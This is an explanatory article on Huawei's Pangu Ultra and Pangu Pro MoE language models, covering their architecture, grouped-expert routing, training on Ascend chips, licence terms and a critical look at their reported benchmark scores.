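# Huawei's Pangu Ultra and Pangu Pro MoE: Large Language Models Trained on Ascend Chips

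## What are Pangu Ultra and Pangu Pro MoE?

Pangu Ultra and Pangu Pro MoE are two large language models that the Chinese technology company Huawei introduced in spring 2025. A large language model learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing, and can then answer questions, write code or work through mathematics. Most developers train such models on graphics processors from the American company Nvidia, but US rules bar Huawei from buying Nvidia's leading chips. Huawei trained both models on Ascend, its own line of AI processors.

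Pangu Ultra came first, in April 2025. It has 135 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and uses all of them for every piece of text it handles. In *Pangu Ultra* (2025), Huawei's Pangu team offered the model to the company's commercial customers. The same team followed in May with Pangu Pro MoE, which has 72 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion of them at a time (*Pangu Pro MoE*, 2025). Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE's parameters for download on 30 June 2025, so outsiders can run and inspect it, but most of what they know about Pangu Ultra comes from Huawei's own account.

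### Parameters, tokens and training

A model's parameters, also called weights, start as small random numbers. In training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with what actually follows and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of predictions, the parameters hold what the model has learned about language and the world. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size and determines how much memory the model needs. Pangu Pro MoE's published weights take two bytes each, or about 144 gigabytes in all, so a user has to spread them over several Ascend chips.

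The pieces of text, called tokens, can be whole words, parts of words, Chinese characters or punctuation marks, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Pangu Ultra's vocabulary has 153,376 tokens. The Pangu team built it by counting frequent strings separately in general Chinese, general English, computer code and mathematics, then merging the lists. If they had counted all the text together, strings from ordinary prose would have taken the places of symbols used in code and mathematics. About 44 percent of the tokens are English and about 27 percent are Chinese. Pangu Pro MoE has a vocabulary of the same size and design.

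Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model only predicts text. Pangu Ultra processed 13.2 trillion tokens in this stage. Huawei's technical paper gives a total of 13 trillion for Pangu Pro MoE, but the model card, a short description that accompanies the download, gives 15 trillion. The card, titled *盘古 Pro MoE* and published by Huawei's developer community, Ascend Tribe, has no breakdown. The paper's figure is better supported because the paper divides the total into 9.6 trillion tokens of general text, 3 trillion weighted towards reasoning, and 0.4 trillion in a closing phase.

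After pre-training, a model can continue a text but is poor at following instructions, which post-training corrects. The Pangu team first used supervised fine-tuning on both models, in which a model learns to imitate worked answers to instructions. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Pangu Pro MoE is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out its working before its answer. The sample code on its model card splits each response into a "thinking" part and a final part.

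Training these models takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, most of it multiplying large tables of numbers. A neural processing unit, or NPU, is a chip specialised for that work, and Huawei uses the term for its Ascend accelerators. A single chip would take too long, so the Pangu team used 8,192 Ascend NPUs for Pangu Ultra and about 4,000 for Pangu Pro MoE. The team had to keep these chips exchanging results without leaving many of them idle.

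### Dense models and mixtures of experts

Both models are transformers, the standard design for language models since the late 2010s. A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step draws in information from the other tokens in the text, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. The two Pangu models differ in their feed-forward networks, which hold most of the parameters.

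Pangu Ultra is a dense model, meaning that every token goes through the same feed-forward network in each layer. It has 94 layers and uses all 135 billion of its parameters to process each token.

A mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts. A small component called the router gives each expert a score for the token at hand. The highest-scoring experts process the token, the rest do nothing, and the layer adds up the results in proportion to the scores. In symbols, if *h* is the list of numbers that represents the token, the output is

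y = G₁(h)·E₁(h) + G₂(h)·E₂(h) + … + G_N(h)·E_N(h)

where Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert *i* and Gᵢ(h) is the weight that the router gives it. For most experts that weight is zero, so the computer can skip them altogether.

Pangu Pro MoE has 48 layers, each with 64 experts of this kind, and the router picks eight of them per token. Four more "shared" experts in each layer process every token, so each token uses 12 of the layer's 68 experts. The layer sizes that the team lists can be used to check the total and active parameter counts. Each expert has about 20.6 million parameters, and 68 experts in each of 48 layers come to 67.4 billion. Attention, the vocabulary tables and the routers add another 4.6 billion, for a total of 72 billion. A single token uses the same 4.6 billion but only 12 experts per layer, which hold 11.9 billion. That makes 16.5 billion active parameters, which matches the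 team's table and which the paper's summary gives as 16 billion.

Pangu Ultra needs roughly eight times as much calculation per token as Pangu Pro MoE, because the work grows with the number of active parameters. All 72 billion of Pangu Pro MoE's parameters have to stay loaded, however, because any expert may be needed for the next token. So it takes up as much memory as a dense model of 72 billion parameters but does about as much arithmetic per token as one of 16 billion. The Pangu team compares its speed with dense models of both 32 and 72 billion parameters.

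In sparse models, which leave most parameters idle, the experts sit on different chips. If the router chooses some experts more often than others, the chips that hold them fall behind while the rest wait. Pangu Pro MoE's main novelty, a variant of this design called Mixture of Grouped Experts, addresses this by requiring the router to choose the same number of experts from each group.

Huawei's engineers argued for both dense and sparse designs. In *Pangu Ultra* they observed that developers tended to use sparse designs above 100 billion parameters and dense ones below. Dense models, they wrote, are usually easier to train, and easier to run efficiently because they use the same parameters every time. They wanted to test whether a large dense model could match the best sparse ones. A month later they published Pangu Pro MoE, a sparse model with fewer than 100 billion parameters, a size at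 which most models were dense. Comparing the two models gives little evidence about which design is better, because they also differ in size and training data.

### The Pangu names

Huawei uses the name Pangu for a series of AI models, including one for weather forecasting, and several of the language models are easy to confuse. Pangu Ultra MoE is a separate model from Pangu Ultra, with 718 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts design. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how Huawei's Pangu team trained that model on about 6,000 Ascend NPUs. The paper appeared in May, shortly before the one on Pangu Pro MoE.

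Huawei presented version 5.5 of the Pangu series, including a model with 718 billion parameters, at its developer conference on 20 June 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Huawei PanGu*. Pangu Ultra MoE is the same size. Version numbers such as 5.5 refer to Huawei's commercial product line, and names such as Ultra and Pro refer to individual models within it.

Huawei publishes its downloadable Pangu models under the name openPangu, which is the name currently in use. In 2026 it released openPangu-2.0-Pro, which has 505 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active. Huawei reports that it pre-trained this successor entirely on Ascend 910B chips, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei open sources 505B openPangu AI drops weights and code* (2026).

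| Model | First described | Design | Total parameters | Ascend chips in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-Σ | 2023 | Mixture of experts | 1.085 trillion | 512 |
| Pangu Ultra | April 2025 | Dense | 135 billion | 8,192 |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | May 2025 | Mixture of experts | 718 billion | About 6,000 |
| Pangu Pro MoE | May 2025 | Mixture of experts | 72 billion | About 4,000 |

### The release of 30 June 2025

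On 30 June, Huawei announced two models, Pangu Pro MoE and a dense Pangu model with 7 billion parameters, along with software for running models on Ascend chips. The weights of Pangu Pro MoE and the basic code for running it were already on GitCode, a Chinese site for sharing software, while the smaller model was to follow, as The Decoder reported in *Huawei is open sourcing AI models from its Pangu series*. A 7-billion-parameter dense model has since circulated under the name openPangu-Embedded-7B.

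Huawei had a commercial reason to give the model away. It called the release a key measure in its "Ascend ecosystem strategy", according to OODAloop's *China's Huawei open sources AI models as it seeks adoption*. The examples on the model card fit that strategy because, as written, they require Ascend hardware. They use either torch-npu, an add-on that lets the common PyTorch software run on Ascend chips, or MindSpore, Huawei's alternative to PyTorch. Within days of the release, an anonymous group compared the model's weights with those of an Alibaba model and alleged copying, which Huawei denied.

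The Pangu Model License Agreement sets the terms of use. Its stated purpose is to allow use of the model and encourage further development of AI. The main exception is in Section 3, under which every licensee agrees not to download, install, run, modify or otherwise use the model within the European Union, "directly or indirectly". The ban also covers integration and deployment, so a company based elsewhere that builds Pangu Pro MoE into a product may not run that product in the EU.

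The licence's ban on use in the EU is most likely a response to the EU's AI Act. The act places duties on anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, even free of charge, and those duties began to apply in August 2025, about a month after the release. The ban lets Huawei argue that it never offered the model there. It matters more to companies and universities, whose lawyers read licences, than to individuals in Europe, whom it does little to stop from downloading the files. A user has also copied the files to Hugging Face, an international site for sharing models.

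The release is more accurately described as "open weights" than as "open source", the term Huawei and much of the press used. The usual definition of open source forbids a licence from discriminating against any group of users, and this licence excludes a whole region.

### Was Pangu Pro MoE the first of its kind?

Huawei has described Pangu Pro MoE as the first model of its kind trained on Ascend chips. Whether this is true depends on what "its kind" includes.

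Huawei had already trained other large language models on Ascend chips before Pangu Pro MoE, including a mixture of experts. Pangu Ultra, which is nearly twice as large, preceded it by a month. In 2023 Huawei researchers described PanGu-Σ (also written PanGu-Sigma), a sparse mixture-of-experts model with 1.085 trillion parameters, which they trained on 512 Ascend 910 chips. PanGu-Σ was trained on 329 billion tokens, or about one for every three parameters, which is little by later standards. Pangu Pro MoE has a fifteenth as many parameters but was trained on some 40 times as much text.

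That distinction does not exclude Pangu Ultra MoE, however. Huawei's team reported taking it through all the stages of modern training, with performance comparable to DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025. Pangu Pro MoE was also not the first mixture of experts designed around Ascend. The team had already chosen the shape of Pangu Ultra MoE by simulating about 10,000 possible configurations on Ascend hardware, and it used a similar method for Pangu Pro MoE.

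Narrower versions of the claim are easier to defend. Pangu Pro MoE was the first model with grouped experts, though only because the same paper introduced the technique. It was also the first mixture of experts in its size class among these Pangu models, since PanGu-Σ and Pangu Ultra MoE are both about ten times as large or more. It was the first of Huawei's large sparse language models that outsiders could download, which is probably the most useful distinction for anyone who wants to check Huawei's results. Other Chinese developers have also trained models on Ascend, so this last claim is safe only for Huawei's own models.

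## How was Pangu Ultra trained on 8,192 Ascend chips?

Models with very many layers, such as Pangu Ultra, tend to become unstable during training, so Huawei's Pangu team changed the design of the layers. Thousands of chips that share one model also tend to spend much of their time waiting for each other. The team reorganised the work on the cluster until the model's own calculations used just over half of the chips' peak arithmetic speed.

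### Architecture

Pangu Ultra's design is close to that of Llama 3, Meta's family of open-weight models. In each of its 94 layers, a token is represented by a list of 12,288 numbers, called its hidden state. In the attention step, 96 "query heads" search the earlier text in parallel. They compare their queries with keys, which describe the information in each earlier token, and collect the matching values, which hold that information. Pangu Ultra has only 8 sets of keys and values, so 12 query heads share each set. The model has to store the keys and values for the whole text while it writes, and sharing them cuts the memory this takes to a twelfth.

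These dimensions account for nearly all of the model's stated size. Each layer has about 327 million parameters in attention and 1,057 million in its feed-forward network, for a total of 130.1 billion across 94 layers. Two tables that convert tokens into hidden states and back add 3.8 billion.

The team wanted a deep model because earlier studies had linked depth to better reasoning. DeepSeek-V3, a sparse Chinese model with five times as many total parameters as Pangu Ultra, has only 61 layers, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

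### Why deep models suffer loss spikes

A model's loss is its prediction error, which should fall steadily during training. A loss spike is a sudden jump in that error. The Pangu team observed that a spike can disrupt the parameters so badly that the model never fully recovers. Spikes also occur in models trained on chemical data. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports none in models with fewer than 10 layers, but they appeared to become more likely as the researchers added layers.

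The likely cause lies in how layers combine their results. In every layer, the attention and feed-forward blocks each add their output to the hidden state. Most current models rescale the hidden state to a standard size before it enters a block:

h ← h + Block(Norm(h))

This formula does not limit the size of the block's output. If some outputs grow too large, so do the gradients, which determine how far the training algorithm moves each parameter, and one oversized move can undo much of what the model has learned. The team offered this as a hypothesis, and it fits their measurements of a test model of the usual design, in which the gradients and the loss spiked together.

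The team's main remedy builds on an existing technique called sandwich normalization, which rescales the output of each block as well as the input:

h ← h + γ · Norm(Block(Norm(h)))

Even then, 188 outputs add up over 94 layers. The team therefore set the starting value of γ according to the number of layers, L, and called the method depth-scaled sandwich normalization. The starting value is c/√L, where c is 0.283 for attention and 0.432 for the feed-forward network, which gives about 0.029 and 0.045 for Pangu Ultra. Unrelated contributions partly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of their number, and dividing by √L keeps the total roughly the same at any depth. In Pangu Ultra, the 188 outputs together start with a spread of about 0.52, close to the 0.5 that the team gave the hidden states entering the first layer. Training can then change γ, and in the finished model it is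 larger in the deeper layers.

A second change, TinyInit, draws the model's initial weights from a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(1/(2dL)), where d is the length of the hidden state. With d = 12,288 and L = 94 layers, that is about 0.00066. A common rule, √(2/(5d)), does not depend on depth and would give about 0.0057, nearly nine times as much. Developers often shrink the weights at the output of each block by a further factor of √L, but TinyInit uses the same standard deviation for all weights except those in the table that turns tokens into hidden states.

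### Tests of the two remedies

The team tested the changes separately in smaller or shorter runs. It trained two models with 13 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens each, one with the usual normalization and one with depth-scaled sandwich normalization. Only the model with the usual normalization had large spikes. The sandwich model also scored higher, with 0.45 against 0.42 on a set of English benchmarks and 0.54 against 0.52 on a Chinese set.

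That comparison doesn't separate the effect of depth scaling from that of the extra normalization, so the team also trained a narrow model with 1.6 billion parameters but the full 94 layers. Plain sandwich normalization still produced some spikes, while the depth-scaled version trained smoothly and reached a lower loss.

The team tested TinyInit by comparing models trained from different starting values for 102 billion tokens. With TinyInit, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge in English, rose from 0.473 to 0.502, and the score on its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval, rose from 0.476 to 0.524. The score on the set of Chinese benchmarks hardly changed, going from 0.538 to 0.537. The team reported no repeated runs, so differences of about 0.01 could be chance, but the larger gains and the disappearance of the spikes are less likely to be.

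Pangu Ultra completed pre-training without a loss spike. Nobody trained a second model of that size without the remedies, so the run does not prove that they were necessary. Other developers have since adopted the normalization method. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a sparse model with 400 billion parameters that used it and trained on 17 trillion tokens without a spike. That model also used several other stabilising techniques, so the result is encouraging but does not isolate the effect of the normalization method.

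### Training data and post-training

Training used 13.2 trillion tokens in three phases. The general phase (12 trillion) was mostly web pages, books and encyclopedias, and 54 percent of its data was general English. The reasoning phase (0.8 trillion) raised the share of mathematics and code from 23 to 65 percent and included much text written by other language models. In the last phase, annealing (0.4 trillion), instructions and worked answers made up a fifth of the data, compared with 2 percent in the first phase.

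The team used versions of its own Pangu models to score documents for cleanliness, fluency, educational value and richness, and sampled higher-scoring documents more often. In a test of the method, a model with 2.6 billion parameters needed 1.6 times as many training tokens to reach the same performance with low-scoring text as with high-scoring text.

Most of the training used sequences of about 4,000 tokens, because longer texts take more computation to process. The team increased the length to 8,000 in the reasoning phase, and then to 32,000 and 128,000 in two late stages. For longer texts, the model also had to represent position differently. Pangu Ultra encodes a token's place in the text as a set of rotations, and a larger value of a constant called the base makes the slowest of them turn more slowly. The team raised the base from 10,000 to 25.6 million so that positions far apart would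 not look alike. To choose the base for each long-text stage, it hid a fact in a long document and tested which value let the model find it best.

About six-sevenths of the post-training examples were reasoning tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic. The reinforcement learning that followed combined fixed checks, which suit problems with a definite answer, with scores from another model. Huawei's paper gives few other details about this stage, although much of Pangu Ultra's final performance probably depends on it.

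### Dividing the work among 8,192 chips

Pangu Ultra's weights take up about 270 gigabytes at two bytes each, and each Ascend chip in the cluster had 64 gigabytes of memory. Training also needs room for gradients and other records, which take up several times as much space as the weights, so one copy of the model had to be spread over many chips. The cluster had 1,024 servers with eight chips each. Fast direct links connected the chips within a server, and a slower network connected the servers.

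The team divided the work in three ways:

- Tensor parallelism splits the large tables of numbers inside each layer among eight chips. They must exchange results several times per layer, so the team kept each group of eight within one server.
- Pipeline parallelism splits the stack of layers into eight stages, each on its own server. Only the hidden states at the boundaries have to cross the slower network.
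- Data parallelism runs 128 copies of the model on different texts and combines their gradients after each step.

Multiplying these gives 8 × 8 × 128 = 8,192 chips.

Pipeline stages are idle for part of every training step. The last stage cannot start until the first texts have passed through the other seven, and the first stage runs out of work while the later ones finish. Splitting the texts into more, smaller portions, called micro-batches, reduces the idle time. For most of the run, each step used 2,048 sequences, or 16 for each of the 128 copies. If each sequence is one micro-batch, every stage works for 16 units of time and is idle for 7, so the idle share is 7/(7 + 16), or 30.4 percent.

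More micro-batches would have meant larger steps or fewer copies of the model, so the team instead used a method from *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021). Each chip handles several short pieces of the stack, taken from different depths, instead of one long piece. Pangu Ultra had six of these "virtual stages" per chip, or 48 pieces of about two layers each. A chip then works through 6 × 16 = 96 short units and waits for the length of only 7 more, so the idle share falls to 7/103, or 6.8 percent. The drawback is more traffic, because hidden states cross between chips six times as often.

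The gain was smaller early on. For the first 1.2 trillion tokens, each step had only 1,024 sequences, and the same division of work would leave chips idle 12.7 percent of the time. The final stage, with 128,000-token texts, had just 96 sequences per step, too few for the 128 copies of the model, so the team also divided each text among several chips. Later tokens in a text have more preceding text to attend to, so each chip received two pieces of every text to even out the work.

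### From 43 to 52 percent utilization

Engineers measure a training run's efficiency by its model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that goes into the model's own calculations. Waiting, moving data and repeating calculations to save memory all lower it. With the pipeline arranged as above, Pangu Ultra's training reached an MFU of about 43 percent.

The team then raised this from 43 to just over 52 percent, mostly by merging operations that the chips had run one after another. In tensor parallelism, for instance, a chip normally finishes a multiplication before sending the result to its neighbours. The merged version splits the multiplication into small parts, and the chip sends the result of each part while computing the next. A merged attention operation also saved memory by reusing one small template to mark which tokens may attend to which. The team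 called the overall gain a "9% relative improvement", but it is 9 percentage points, or about 21 percent in relative terms.

For a run of this size, 52 percent is high. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 38 percent for its 405-billion-parameter model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, during a stage that used very long texts. Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* run reached 30 percent on Ascend, partly because a mixture of experts has to send tokens between chips. But MFU compares a chip only with its own peak. If an Ascend chip peaks at 256 trillion operations per second (256 teraFLOPS), as *Pangu Pro MoE* states, then 52 percent is 133 teraFLOPS. Meta's 38 percent was 380 teraFLOPS per chip, nearly three times as much.

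### How much computation, and how long?

Huawei did not say how long the training took, but its figures allow an estimate. The usual rule, as in *ÜberWeb* (2026), is 6 operations per parameter per token: 2 to make the prediction and about 4 to work out the corrections. For Pangu Ultra this gives

6 × (135 × 10⁹) × (13.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.07 × 10²⁵ operations.

The research group Epoch AI got nearly the same number, 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in *models over 1e25 flop*. The Pangu team put the training compute at about 29 percent of what Meta used for its 405-billion-parameter Llama.

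At 256 teraFLOPS per chip and 52 percent utilization, 8,192 chips perform about 1.09 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second. Pre-training alone would take them an estimated 9.8 million seconds, or roughly 16 weeks, not counting breakdowns or restarts.

The peak speed is the weakest part of the calculation. *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists the older Ascend 910A at 256 teraFLOPS with 32 gigabytes of memory, and the 910B at 294.9 teraFLOPS with 64 gigabytes. The chips in Pangu Ultra's cluster had 64 gigabytes, so they were most likely 910Bs. *AscendFHE* (2026) used Huawei's software to derive almost the same peak, 295 teraFLOPS, for a version called the 910B3. But *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) reports estimates of 376 to 400 teraFLOPS for the 910B, and says Huawei has never published specifications for the chip itself.

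If the team calculated its 52 percent utilization from a peak of 295 teraFLOPS per chip, the estimated run time would fall to about 14 weeks, or to about 10 weeks with a peak of 400. If it used 256, the estimate would remain 16 weeks, but the actual utilization of a 295-teraFLOPS chip would have been about 45 percent.

### Scores against DeepSeek-R1

The team compared the finished model mainly with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3.

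| Benchmark | Subject | Pangu Ultra | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 80.8 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 74.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 66.5 | 65.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 84.4 | 84.0 |
| Arena-Hard | Open-ended requests | 91.5 | 92.3 |

Most of these gaps are too small to rank the models. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one point, averaged over repeated attempts, is less than a third of a problem. Even the largest gap, on GPQA Diamond, is about five questions out of 198. The scores support the team's more modest description of its results as "competitive" with DeepSeek-R1. Pangu Ultra achieved them with a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's total parameters, but it does more calculation per token because DeepSeek-R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token.

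The team also reported that Pangu Ultra scored much higher than other dense models. On AIME 2024, for example, it scored 80.8, compared with 16.0 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Those other models were not reasoning models, so the gap is probably due more to reasoning training than to Pangu Ultra's size or architecture.

### The puzzling base-model scores

The team also tested the pre-trained version of Pangu Ultra, and some of the numbers are inconsistent. The last column below comes from the *Pangu Pro MoE* paper, and the others come from the *Pangu Ultra* paper.

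| Test | Pangu Ultra | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 61.0 | 80.6 | 86.0 | 89.0 | 79.2 |
| RACE-High (reading) | 97.0 | 50.3 | 56.8 | 51.3 | 93.0 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 99.0 | 84.8 | 89.2 | 88.9 | 93.1 |
| C3 (Chinese reading) | 99.0 | 76.7 | 79.7 | 78.6 | 96.3 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.4 | 85.0 | 84.4 | 87.1 | 84.2 |

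Pangu Ultra scores almost twice as high as its rivals on RACE-High, a set of English exams for Chinese high-school students, but the scores may not be comparable. Qwen2.5-32B scores 93.0, while a larger model from the same family scores 50.3. The smaller model is not plausibly that much better, so the two may have been scored differently.

All the rival models' scores in the Pangu Ultra comparison match those in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* to the decimal, so the Pangu team almost certainly copied them. DeepSeek scored RACE by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a model. In this method, which DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-VL* (2024), the tester computes the perplexity of each option and counts the option with the lowest as the model's answer. A model can lose points this way because a wrong option is worded more predictably than the right one. The Pangu team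 wrote that it scored most tests by exact matching against the correct answer, which suggests that its model wrote out its choices. If so, the two sets of scores are not comparable.

On DROP, by contrast, DeepSeek let models write their answers freely, and Pangu Ultra scored 61.0, some 20 points below even Pangu Pro MoE's 81.1. DROP scores depend on how many words an answer shares with the correct one, so wordy answers could have lowered Pangu Ultra's score. The low score could also reflect a real weakness, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

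Thirteen of Pangu Ultra's 28 base-model scores are whole numbers, when we would expect about three by chance. The team may have rounded the scores or tested the model on samples of 100 questions. If the samples were that small, differences of a few points mean little.

The scoring method matters for the team's claim that Pangu Ultra led on most English tests and all the Chinese ones. DeepSeek scored 13 of the 28 tests by perplexity, and Pangu Ultra beat DeepSeek-V3 on 11 of those 13. On the other 15, where DeepSeek had models write out their answers, Pangu Ultra won seven, lost seven and tied one.

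## How does Pangu Pro MoE keep its chips evenly busy, and how well does it perform?

Pangu Pro MoE does about an eighth as much arithmetic per token as Pangu Ultra, but this makes it faster only if its chips share the work evenly. Huawei's Pangu team divided the 64 experts in each layer into eight groups and made the router pick one expert from each group, which gives every chip the same number of expert computations. The model scores about as well as Alibaba's dense reasoning model Qwen3-32B. When serving many users at once, it also produced more text per chip than a dense model of that size.

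### The busiest chip sets the pace

If 64 experts are spread evenly over eight chips, each chip holds eight. An ordinary router picks the eight highest-scoring experts for a token regardless of which chips hold them, so one chip may have four of the chosen experts and another none, and the layer can't finish until the busiest chip does.

In *Pangu Pro MoE*, the team measured this with an imbalance score:

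imbalance score = (T_max − T_min) / B

T_max and T_min are the numbers of expert computations on the busiest and least busy chips, counting one computation each time an expert processes a token. B is the number of tokens in the batch. A batch of 16 tokens needs 128 computations, an average of 16 per chip. If the busiest chip has 21 and the least busy has 11, the score is (21 − 11)/16, or about 0.6.

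The team simulated batches of 16 tokens with experts chosen at random, and the score was almost always above zero. With random selection, the busiest chip gets about 21 computations on average, so the layer takes roughly a third longer than it would with an even split. In a batch of 1,024 tokens, chance differences largely cancel, and the busiest chip gets only about 4 percent more than an even share. But real routers don't choose at random. They pick some experts more often than others, and larger batches don't remove that imbalance.

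### One expert from each group

The team called its remedy Mixture of Grouped Experts (MoGE). In each layer, a token goes through these steps:

1. The router computes a raw score for each of the 64 experts from the token's hidden state.
2. A function called softmax turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If zᵢ is the raw score of expert *i*, its new score is Sᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₆₄)).
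3. In each group of eight experts, the router keeps the expert with the highest score and sets the other seven scores to zero.
4. The layer adds up the outputs of the eight chosen experts, weighted by their scores, and adds the output of the four shared experts.

Each chip holds one or more whole groups of the 64 experts. With eight chips, each token activates exactly one expert per chip, and with four chips it activates two per chip. The imbalance score is therefore always zero.

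An ordinary router choosing 8 of 64 experts at random would pick one from each group only 0.38 percent of the time. There are about 4.43 billion possible combinations, and only 8⁸ of them, or about 16.8 million, have one expert in each group. MoGE allows only those combinations, so its choice is always even.

The rule can exclude experts that the router scored highly. If a token's two best experts are in the same group, it can use only one of them. If the scores were unrelated to the grouping, on average 5.4 of the eight highest-scoring experts would be selected, and lower-scoring experts would fill the other places. The actual loss is probably smaller, because the router and the experts train under this rule from the start and can adapt to it.

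### What the rule costs in quality

The Pangu team did not publish a comparison of MoGE with ordinary routing in otherwise identical models, so its results do not show how much the rule reduces quality. Other researchers have since measured this on a smaller scale. In *TerraceMoE*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 13 billion parameters and 128 experts in eight groups. Four of the models used the eight highest-scoring experts regardless of group, and four used one expert from each group.

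The grouped models had a slightly higher loss on text held back from training, by 0.009 on average, which means they gave the correct next token a probability about 0.9 percent lower. The difference appeared in all four pairs of runs, so it is probably real, but it was far below 0.1, the largest difference Xue and colleagues had decided in advance to accept. Their models trained on 63 billion tokens, about half a percent of what Pangu Pro MoE processed, and the difference could change at full scale.

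Shanghai AI Laboratory used the same rule in a one-trillion-parameter model, described in *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026). Its researchers wanted to keep chips from waiting and from crashing, since an overloaded chip can run out of memory. The rule evidently works at that size, but they did not compare the model's quality with that of a model using ordinary routing.

Huawei may have since stopped grouping experts. Its model card *openPangu-R-72B-2512* describes a later model of nearly the same size, which picks 8 of 80 experts and balances the load by adjusting a bias for each expert. The card doesn't mention groups. For the much larger Pangu Ultra MoE, the team had already used software that predicts the load and moves experts between chips (*Pangu Ultra MoE*).

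### Balance within each group

MoGE evens out the work between groups, but the router could still pick the same expert in a group every time. The chips would stay equally busy, but the other seven experts would learn almost nothing and their parameters would go to waste. To prevent this, the team added a penalty called an auxiliary loss to the model's prediction error during training:

auxiliary loss = α · (f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + f₆₄p₆₄)

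Here pᵢ is the average softmax score of expert *i* over the batch, and fᵢ is its share of the tokens, scaled so that an expert with an average load has a value of 1. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. If all experts are used perfectly evenly, the sum in brackets is 1. If the router always chose the same eight experts and split the entire score among them, each would have f = 8 and the sum would be 8. Training reduces the penalty by lowering the scores of overused experts. The team found that computing the scores for this penalty over all 64 experts worked better than computing them separately for each group, but gave no figures.

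The team found that the experts in each group of the finished model handled nearly equal shares of ordinary web text, close to the ideal of 12.5 percent of tokens each. The shares were much less even on mathematics and code, especially in deeper layers, which suggests that some experts had specialised. The team also compared the model with DeepSeek-V2, an earlier Chinese mixture of experts in which the busiest expert handled up to 30 percent of the tokens. That comparison covered only the first mixture-of-experts layer, where Pangu Pro MoE's own experts are most evenly used.

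The effect on running times was also smaller than an imbalance score of zero suggests. During training, the team measured the largest gap between chips in the time they took for two operations, and MoGE cut this gap by "over 50%". The imbalance score counts computations, not how long each one takes. A chip whose tokens all go to one expert may finish sooner than one that has to switch between several, which probably explains some of the remaining gap.

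### A shape chosen by simulation

The team chose the model's dimensions to suit two Huawei products for running trained models, the Ascend 800I A2 server and the less powerful Ascend 300I Duo card. It first ruled out sizes that would be too slow or too large for a single server, and its engineers then drew up a shortlist from experience. A simulator estimated each candidate's speed from the chips' arithmetic speed, memory and connections, and searched for the best way to divide the model among the chips.

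The candidates had 60 to 80 billion parameters, 40 to 64 layers and hidden states of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers. Chips have to send more data in each exchange when the hidden state is longer, and exchange data more often when there are more layers. The selected design had 48 layers and a hidden state of 5,120 numbers.

The team had tested its simulation method on training runs for *Pangu Ultra MoE*. The simulator predicted 15.49 seconds for a training step that took 17.20, and 3.03 seconds for a smaller model's step that took 3.40. Both predictions were about 10 percent too low, which has little effect on the ranking of candidates if the error is similar for all of them. The team did not report a similar check for Pangu Pro MoE, where the simulator had to predict how fast the model would generate answers.

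A speed simulator cannot predict how well a model will learn. In small experiments for Pangu Ultra MoE, 256 small experts gave a clearly lower training loss than 64 larger ones with the same number of active parameters. The search for Pangu Pro MoE considered only 32 to 64 experts, so the team may have given up some quality for speed here as well.

### Training

To train on about 4,000 Ascend NPUs, the team again split the model's layers into pipeline stages, this time five of them with five pieces each. The model's 48 layers do not divide evenly into 25 pieces, so the team added two layers that do nothing, giving each piece two layers.

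Pre-training had the same three phases as Pangu Ultra's:

- The general phase (9.6 trillion tokens) used a broad mixture of text, including a large amount from industry, in sequences of about 4,000 tokens.
- The reasoning phase (3 trillion) had more science, mathematics and code, including worked solutions that other models had written. The team lengthened the sequences to 32,000 tokens to fit long solutions.
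- The annealing phase (0.4 trillion) used the best and most difficult material, and about a fifth of it was in the form of instructions.

The reasoning phase was nearly four times as long as Pangu Ultra's, and the team credited this data with much of the model's performance for its size. Assuming 6 operations per active parameter per token, pre-training took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, an eighth of Pangu Ultra's total.

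In supervised fine-tuning, three-quarters of the examples were reasoning tasks. The team saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, at several points in this stage and merged them into one. If Θ₀ stands for the parameters before fine-tuning, the merged model is

Θ = Θ₀ + λ₁D₁ + λ₂D₂ + …

where D₁ is the average change from Θ₀ among the checkpoints from the first pass through the data, D₂ is the same for the second pass, and so on. The λs are weights that set how much each pass counts. The aim was to combine strengths from different points in training, but the team published no comparison with an unmerged model.

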